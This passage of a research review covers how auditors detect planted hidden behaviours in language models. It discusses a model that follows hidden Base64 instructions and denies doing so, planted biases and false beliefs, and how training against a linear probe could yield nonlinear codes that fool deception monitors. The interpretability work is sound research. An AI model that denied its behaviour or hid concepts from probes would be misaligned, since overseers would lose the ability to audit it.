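At q = 1 this is the planted model, and at q = 0 it is the original. Wang and colleagues tried this on a medical model they had trained to recommend aggressive treatment to young patients. As they lowered q, its accuracy on medical questions rose from 82% to as much as 97% of the original's. The bias stayed about as frequent down to q = 0.8 and first fell below the level the researchers required at q = 0.6.

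Retraining made some of the Pando models easier to audit. One model's decisions depended mainly on the car's brand. For each of ten cars, the logit lens listed the 50 highest-scoring words at every layer. Among the BMWs that the model had rejected, the brand reached the top ten 13 times before retraining and 64 times afterwards. Before retraining, an automated auditor given these lists usually proposed a rule about price alone. Afterwards, it usually included the brand, and its accuracy rose from 56% to 76%. Across all 80 models, changes in the four scores explained a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. Of the other tools, only circuit tracing showed a significant link, and that result was less robust.

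Differences in rule difficulty can easily produce such a correlation. In the released Pando models, automated auditors did better on models that had kept more of their abilities, whichever tool the auditors used. So did an auditor with no tool, which saw only ten answers and never interacted with the model, so the abilities the model had kept couldn't have helped it. Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to the rules, since a simple rule is easy to guess and training a model to follow it does less damage. Once they controlled for rule difficulty, the correlations disappeared. Comparing each model with its own retrained version avoids this problem because both follow the same rule.

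### Why the two studies seem to clash

Wang and colleagues also ran the logit lens and activation oracles on 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Within each quirk, the logit lens found more quirk-related words in the models that scored higher on MMLU (rank correlation 0.76). So the models closest to their originals were the easiest to read. Szablewski and colleagues, however, had found that the integrated models, which are also very close to their originals, were among the hardest to read.

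The integrated models are realistic in both groups' senses of the word, so the difference in definitions explains less than one might expect. On Wang and colleagues' tests, these models did about as well as the original or better, and a judge could barely tell their reasoning apart from the original's.

Access to the original model makes the main difference. The correlation of 0.76 is for the logit lens applied to the planted model's activations alone, and it falls to 0.16 when the lens is applied to their difference from the original model's. For the oracles, the correlation is slightly negative with or without the original. The OLMo submarine models show the reversal clearly. The table combines Wang and colleagues' MMLU scores with Szablewski and colleagues' logit lens results, measured as the share of probability on quirk-related words at the best layer.

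| Training | MMLU, relative to the original | Lens on the difference | Lens on the planted model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preferences | 1.000 | 3.4% | 0.081% |
| Preferences only | 0.996 | 20.8% | 0.054% |
| Preferences and unrelated data | 0.995 | 9.5% | 0.051% |
| Transcripts only | 0.978 | 68.7% | 0.024% |
| Transcripts and unrelated data | 0.921 | 16.2% | 0.024% |

The integrated model is the hardest to read in the third column and the easiest in the fourth. The fourth column matters more in practice because auditors of a new commercial model often have no version of it without the suspected behaviour.

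But the numbers in the fourth column are tiny, and they all come from a middle layer where Szablewski and colleagues found nothing above their noise level without using the original model. The most common "submarine" word in the integrated model was "/sub", which looks more like part of a file path than a reference to submarines. If the original model produces such fragments too, a model closer to it would score higher here even if the score reflected nothing about its quirk. Wang and colleagues' word list doesn't cover the original model, so it can't rule this out. Most of the correlation also comes from the difference between models trained with DPO and the rest, since the DPO models usually had higher MMLU and logit-lens scores.

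The Pando result doesn't have this weakness, since the brand became more prominent exactly where the rule depended on it, but it still doesn't support a general law. Wang and colleagues trained 163 medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age, and counted how many bias-related words the Jacobian lens revealed. For race, the lens revealed more of these words in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For gender and age, it revealed fewer in models with better conversation quality (correlations of −0.40 and −0.49).

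A contributor to the discussion of *Three types of model organism* separates models built to resemble a real case from worst-case models, which are meant to show how hard a problem can get and need not look natural. A model with a planted nonlinear encoding is closer to a worst case. It can show that a tool misses such an encoding even if ordinary training never produces one, but the tool's miss rate on it should not be treated as an estimate for ordinary models.

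### Audits that erase the secret

Some auditing methods fine-tune the model under investigation, for example to make it more honest. In 2026, researchers tried this on a 70-billion-parameter model that followed hidden Base64 instructions and denied doing so, like one of the models Cywiński and colleagues had built. The honesty training taught the model to admit factual mistakes.

| | Before honesty training | After |
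|---|---|---|
| Follows the hidden instruction | 81% | 8% |
| Confesses when asked, with a hidden instruction in the prompt | 0.6% | 59% |
| Confesses when asked, with no hidden instruction in the prompt | not reported | 28% |

Most confessions described behavior the model no longer showed, so an auditor who counted only confessions would have wrongly called the method a success. The type of training hardly mattered. After training on just 500 examples of ordinary instruction data, the model followed about 8% of the hidden instructions. A second model, trained never to use the word "smile", used it in response to 175 of 200 prompts after 4,000 such examples.

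A likely reason is that the planted skill doesn't help with the new training data, so nothing stops training from overwriting it. Altered beliefs may last a little longer. In one model, the planted false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal still appeared 29% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, down from 77%.

Fine-tuning can also bring out a planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes an audit that trains only 5% of a model's parameters on 450 blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. In four of five test models, this brought out the behaviour about as well as training all the parameters, but only when the examples matched what the makers had planted. The exception was laziness, which all five models struggled to learn. The auditor has to guess the behaviour first, and a wrong guess might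 erase it.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) looks for sturdier test models. Until they exist, anyone who fine-tunes a planted model during an audit should remeasure the behaviour afterwards. If the builder also planted a particular encoding, the auditor should repeat its acceptance tests too.

### Weak, spread out or nonlinear

None of these experiments shows how the hard-to-read models store their quirks. The oracles and steering were tested on prompts unrelated to the quirk, so success means that training left a trace that is always present. A model without such a trace could still store its quirk along a single clear direction whenever the trigger appears.

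If tools also do poorly on prompts that contain the trigger, the quirk may change the activations only slightly. Matching how often the quirk appears doesn't rule this out, because a small change along a direction that strongly affects later layers can alter the answer as much as a large change along one that affects them weakly. The change could also be large in total but spread over many directions, so that it looks like noise along each one. Or the model could use a nonlinear encoding such as a band code.

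These explanations predict different results for an auditor with plenty of labelled examples. Let the quirk shift the activation by half a standard deviation along one axis (weak), by half a standard deviation along each of 64 independent axes (spread out), or into a band around zero with the same average as before (nonlinear). Simple arithmetic then gives these AUCs:

| Readout | Weak | Spread out | Band code |
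|---|---|---|---|
| Best single axis | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe on all axes | 0.64 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic probe on all axes | 0.64 | 0.998 | close to 1 |
| Linear probe after the shift doubles | 0.76 | close to 1 | 0.50 |

An SAE latent or a list of top words is more like the first row, so either could miss a quirk that an ordinary linear probe detects almost perfectly.

To test the submarine quirk, the researcher would start with military prompts. The probe should predict whether the planted model is about to mention submarines, because a probe for "military subject" would succeed on any language model. Some prompts can lead to submarines even without the quirk, so the researcher also has to run the same probes on a clean twin, trained on similar texts without the quirk.

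Next, the researcher would vary the strength of the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues propose, but did not try, training the same quirk at several rates of expression. Averaging the quirky model's weights with the original model's, as Wang and colleagues did, takes less compute. But it may also change how the model stores the quirk, so the researcher should check the results against a few retrained models.

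Swapping parts of the activation would then show what the model uses. The researcher replaces the values on the probe's best axes, one after another, with values from a prompt where the model doesn't mention submarines. A weak quirk on one axis disappears with the first swap, whereas one spread across several axes fades gradually as more are swapped. With a band code, the first swap also removes the quirk, but adding a fixed vector removes it from some prompts and creates it in others.

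Real models won't match the table this neatly, and one model may combine several forms of storage. The researcher therefore needs a reference model for each form of storage, all showing the same quirk equally often, to compare with the integrated and distilled models. Builders could make the weak and spread-out references with a linear readout. The third reference, a language model with a known nonlinear encoding, is still missing.

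## Whether networks form nonlinear encodings without being told to

That missing model is worth building only if ordinary training could produce something like it. If networks always store the features they use as directions, an auditor loses nothing by using tools that miss band codes. The evidence differs between small networks, pretrained language models and models under pressure to conceal something, and a finding about one kind may not apply to the others.

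### Sequences in small recurrent networks

The clearest natural case is the onion representation in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30. A GRU's memory is a single vector. After the last token, the network has to reproduce the sequence from that vector, taking each token it produces as its next input. Training rewarded only correct answers. Even the narrowest networks got at least 95% of the sequences right.

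The researchers tested three hypotheses about the final vector:

1. Each position in the sequence has its own set of directions.
2. Each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own set of directions. Having just produced "b", the network could then look up which token follows "b".
3. All positions share the same directions, and the scale shows which position a token came from.

They tested the first two with interchange interventions that used a trained rotation. For the third, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, and used these to replace one token with another. The table gives the share of interventions that worked. Width is the number of values in the network's vector.

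| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The test in the first row is harder than the others because it changed about half of the positions at once instead of one token. The second and third rows are the fairer comparison, with values of 0.01 and 0.87 at width 64. When the researchers fixed the terms that make the scale depend on position, instead of training them, the onion intervention worked only 21% of the time.

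The way a GRU updates its vector shows how an onion can form:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + zₜ·uₜ

Here uₜ is the new content and zₜ is a gate between 0 and 1, with a separate gate for each value in the vector. In a network of width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together. For example, gates of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 store three tokens at scales of 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10. In a network of width 1,024, the gates closed abruptly and at different times. A value whose gate stays open through the second token and then closes keeps only the second token, so each position is stored in its own set of values.

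Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network forms an onion because its vector is too small to give every token a separate direction in every position. That would require the network to distinguish about 300 directions in a vector of 48 or 64 values, while an onion needs only 30 directions, used at several scales.

But a lack of space can't fully explain the onion encoding, because networks of the same small widths stored the sequence linearly when they were trained without their own output as input. The feedback matters because it lets a network read the onion one token at a time. Once the network has produced the first token, it gets that token back and can subtract it, which leaves the second token as the largest.

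The onion intervention also works on the wide networks, although they store positions linearly. It learns a separate scale for every value in the vector, and it can approximate gates that shut abruptly by combining values that fade at different rates. Its success therefore doesn't prove that a network uses an onion. The evidence that the small networks use one is that both linear interventions fail on them.

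Csordás and colleagues expect that onions could also form in transformers, but did not test any. A transformer needs one less for this task, since attention can read the earlier tokens directly instead of relying on a single vector that stores them all. State-space models seem a likelier place to look, because they are a newer design that, like older recurrent networks, carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. An onion would be an awkward way to store a hidden objective, because a network can read the items only in order.

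### Stone colour on an Othello board

The first well-known claim of a nonlinear encoding in a transformer concerned a small model trained on Othello games. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, Li and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues then overturned that conclusion using linear probes for the current player's stones.

The rules of the game may explain why the model stores ownership. A legal move has to trap a line of the opponent's stones between the new stone and one of the player's own. This rule is the same for both players, so predicting legal moves requires information about who owns each stone but not about its colour.

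As people often say, this result supports linear encodings, at least for the features that the model uses. But the activations also contain colour, which linear probes recovered poorly. Since colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn, the model contains a conjunctive code for it that nobody planted.

An auditor could run into the same problem with a planted loyalty. Suppose a model represents whether a text favours the user's country and which of two countries the user comes from. An auditor who trains a linear probe for "favours country A" on users from both countries would be looking for an exclusive-or of these two features. Training a separate probe for each country's users would solve the problem.

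### Circles and spirals

Pretrained language models arrange some features along curves. Examples in the survey by Lee and colleagues include circles for days of the week and months of the year in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. At the last layer of three other models, the numbers used in two-digit addition lie on a spiral.

Whether these count as nonlinear depends on the definition. Lee and colleagues list them as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe such features as linear but irreducibly multi-dimensional. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

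Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that, in practice, the number of dimensions a feature needs matters less than whether features combine by addition. He reasoned that most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if some features need several dimensions, but researchers have to start again if features don't combine by addition.

Whether an auditor's linear probe works depends more on which days it must separate than on the fact that the days are encoded in a circle. It can pick out a single day or a weekend. But if a model misbehaves on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, no straight line in the plane of the circle can separate those days from the rest, because Tuesday and Thursday lie between them. A linear probe might still succeed by using directions outside that plane, since the model probably also represents the names of the days.

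These curves are little evidence that networks form the more unusual planted codes on their own. The model encodes the day in the angle, whereas BlueDot's bullseye uses the distance from the centre to encode whether a country is present.

### Exclusive-ors that nobody asked for

Even if the Othello model lacks a direction for an exclusive-or, larger language models seem to represent exclusive-ors linearly, including ones with no apparent use. One researcher who tried to refute this claim ended up confirming it.

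The researcher tested Llama 2 13B on true and false statements about where cities are, together with their negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". A linear probe at layer 14 detected whether exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains 'not'" was true, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although there is no obvious reason for a language model to compute this exclusive-or. The same was true of every other pair of features the researcher tried.

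The finding may not hold for all models or features. Another researcher tested a different model and got above 90% accuracy on the single features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. When the four combinations of the two features are equally common, a single threshold can reach 75% even if the model has no direction for the exclusive-or.

A network can get an exclusive-or almost for free once it computes something else. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, and suppose one neuron responds when both are present:

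n = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

This neuron outputs 2 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. A transformer keeps x₁ and x₂ in the residual stream and adds n to it, so a weighted sum of the three can recover the product:

x₁·x₂ = 2n − x₁ − x₂ − 1

The product is −1 exactly when the features differ. A model that needs to know whether a person is called both "Michael" and "Jordan" therefore also gets a direction for "one name but not the other". This direction is weak if the neuron responds only weakly to the combination, but many such neurons together can produce a readable signal, much like the linear copies that survived in some planted networks.

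In the Llama test, the exclusive-or was weaker than the two features it combines. The word "not" dominated the first principal component and the speaker dominated the third, while their exclusive-or was visible only from the sixth component onwards.

This makes it harder to plant a conjunctive code in a language model, because the code stays nonlinear only until some neuron responds to both features and writes the result into the residual stream. For the same reason, conjunctive codes are probably less common in large transformers than the number of possible feature pairs would suggest.

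### Why linear storage might be the default

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect linear encodings. Much of a network consists of weighted sums, which can process a feature stored as a direction with little distortion. However, the paper calls the strong claim that all features are stored as directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

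*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes a more ambitious argument. The final matrix that scores the vocabulary and the part of an attention head that determines what to copy both read the residual stream only through weighted sums. Suppose one of these parts reads a feature from an activation a as w·a. Two activations with the same value of the feature must then give the same w·a, so they can differ only at right angles to w. The feature therefore occupies the same directions in every context.

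The proof is correct, but the theorem covers only features that a weighted sum can recover, and these are linear by definition. It doesn't rule out that models also use nonlinear features. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used to decide which positions an attention head attends to may behave differently. MLPs may be another exception, since they can combine several weighted sums nonlinearly.

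Many current language models even have neurons that can read a conjunctive code in one step. These gated neurons multiply two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a smooth function. If the first sum is x₁ and the second x₂, a common version computes

x₁·σ(x₁)·x₂

with the same σ as in logistic regression. This is positive when the two features agree (0.73 or 0.27) and negative when they differ (−0.73 or −0.27). So the architecture doesn't make conjunctive codes expensive to read. It does make them short-lived, because the neuron that reads the code writes a linear answer back into the residual stream.

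The same paper's experiment is more informative than its theorem. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output matrix with a small neural network. The model was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on this network's input activations was right only about 20% of the time. Guessing would give 1%, so part of the answer was still linearly readable. With other random initial weights, the model arranged the numbers in circles and the linear probe succeeded.

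A transformer can form a largely nonlinear encoding even when nothing discourages a linear one, provided that whatever reads the encoding is nonlinear. This applies to middle layers too, because the layers after them form a nonlinear network. If only the shape of the output mattered, we would expect linear encodings to give way to nonlinear ones in the middle layers.

The main theories of why encodings are linear, including one based on the training objective and gradient descent, cover only the last layer. But Lee and colleagues note that probes and steering mostly work best in middle layers, while the nonlinear examples in their survey come mostly from the last layer. Linearity in the middle layers, where auditors rely on it most, therefore still lacks a good explanation.

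How often a fact appears in the training data may also matter. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues found a linear map from subject to object when the two often appear together in training, as with a country and its capital, but not when they rarely do, as with a company and its chief executive. The model might store rare facts nonlinearly, but it might instead store them in another layer or retrieve them over many steps.

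### Linear maps come last

Training seems to make the variables a model uses easier to isolate. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues tested alignment maps on Pythia-410M at different stages of training, using the indirect object identification task. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect interchange-intervention accuracy at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy later in training. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's ability to do the task.

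The linear map's improvement is the better evidence, because a rotation is much less flexible and the result is therefore less likely to come from the map itself. It suggests that training gathers the variable into a set of directions, but the evidence covers only one variable in one language model.

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in August 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to encode a causal variable nonlinearly. A causal variable is one that the model uses to produce its answer. In the same year, Sutter and colleagues cited strong evidence that deep networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. These statements are compatible because that evidence includes the onions, which were found in small recurrent networks, and the curves, which Geiger, Harding and Icard count as linear.

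The lack of known examples is some evidence that networks rarely form nonlinear encodings on their own. Researchers have found linear encodings for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and truthfulness, among others, which would be surprising if most encodings were nonlinear. However, as Geiger, Harding and Icard observe, those researchers assumed that a linear transformation would reveal the variable. Linear tools can't find many counterexamples, and because unrestricted nonlinear maps find an apparent one everywhere, even a genuine example would be hard to confirm.

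### Neurons with two jobs

Later work has produced candidates but apparently no clear counterexample as of early December 2026. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) found that a learned nonlinear edit changes refusal more than linear edits do. This doesn't establish that the models store refusal nonlinearly, because a more flexible edit can also change other things that affect the answer.

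Other candidates come from a debate about single neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in language models are understandable. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the claim is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron's positive and negative values can have separate jobs.

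Suppose chess and opera are each the subject of 1% of texts, and a neuron has the value +1 for texts about chess, −1 for texts about opera and 0 for everything else. This looks like a nonlinear encoding, since one axis carries two features.

| Question | Best linear readout |
|---|---|
| Is the text about chess? | perfect, with a threshold at 0.5 |
| Is the text about opera? | perfect, with a threshold at −0.5 |
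| Is the text about either? | AUC = 0.5 |

Each job is linearly readable on its own, and only the combined question of whether either subject is present has a band code. That code would matter for an audit only if later layers used it, for instance because both subjects trigger the same hidden behaviour. Nobody appears to have shown that later layers in a pretrained model use such a code. Steering is still harder when the jobs are separate, because pushing the neuron towards chess also pushes it away from opera.

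*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the last few layers of Llama 3.1 8B that works through its negative values. It helps produce the name "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributes its activation times a fixed vector w, so this one adds a multiple of −w when its activation is negative. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

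Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, which is encouraging for auditors. But their method describes each neuron by the fixed vector it adds, so it can't show whether the sum of many neurons' contributions forms a ring or a band.

The debate also bears on whether large models are short of space, as the small GRUs were when they formed onions. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together for lack of room. The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse and predictable, which would suggest little crowding.

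In reply, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. More neurons therefore write into the residual stream for each token, and probes and SAEs usually read from that stream. It could still carry many signals at once even if every neuron had one clear function.

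### Pressure on answers and pressure on activations

Training can pressure a model to conceal a secret by penalising answers that reveal it, or by penalising activations from which a linear classifier can read it. Only the second penalty directly discourages linear encodings.

Training a model only on its answers seems to leave much of how it stores information unchanged. The logit lens could still recover a secret word from models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to withhold it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Most of the methods it tested for removing hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead. If a fine-tuned behaviour is built from existing neurons, it will probably keep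 the encoding that pretraining produced, which is linear for most features known so far.

Pressure on activations has produced nonlinear encodings in small classifiers, such as the sphere and the two lobes, though linear copies often survived. The resulting codes resemble natural ones only in part:

| Planted code | Closest case without such pressure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Onion | GRUs of width 48 and 64 | Small recurrent networks, which read the items in order |
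| Conjunctive code | Stone colour in the Othello model | The model has no apparent use for colour |
| Band | Neurons with a job for each sign | A linear probe can read each job |
| Ring read by its radius | Days of the week on a circle | The angle carries the value |

Only the onion has a natural counterpart that a network is known to use. An auditor of an ordinary pretrained model therefore has more reason to worry about rare features, faint signals and badly chosen concepts than about bullseyes. Nonlinear codes become a greater concern if the developers used a linear probe's output as a training signal, for example to discourage a model from representing deception. Passing the same probe afterwards would be weak evidence that the concept is absent, and a test model with a planted nonlinear code would resemble the situation the auditor faces. It is unclear how readily a large language model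 would form such a code under that pressure, because the networks known to have done so are tiny and have no residual stream to preserve a linear copy.
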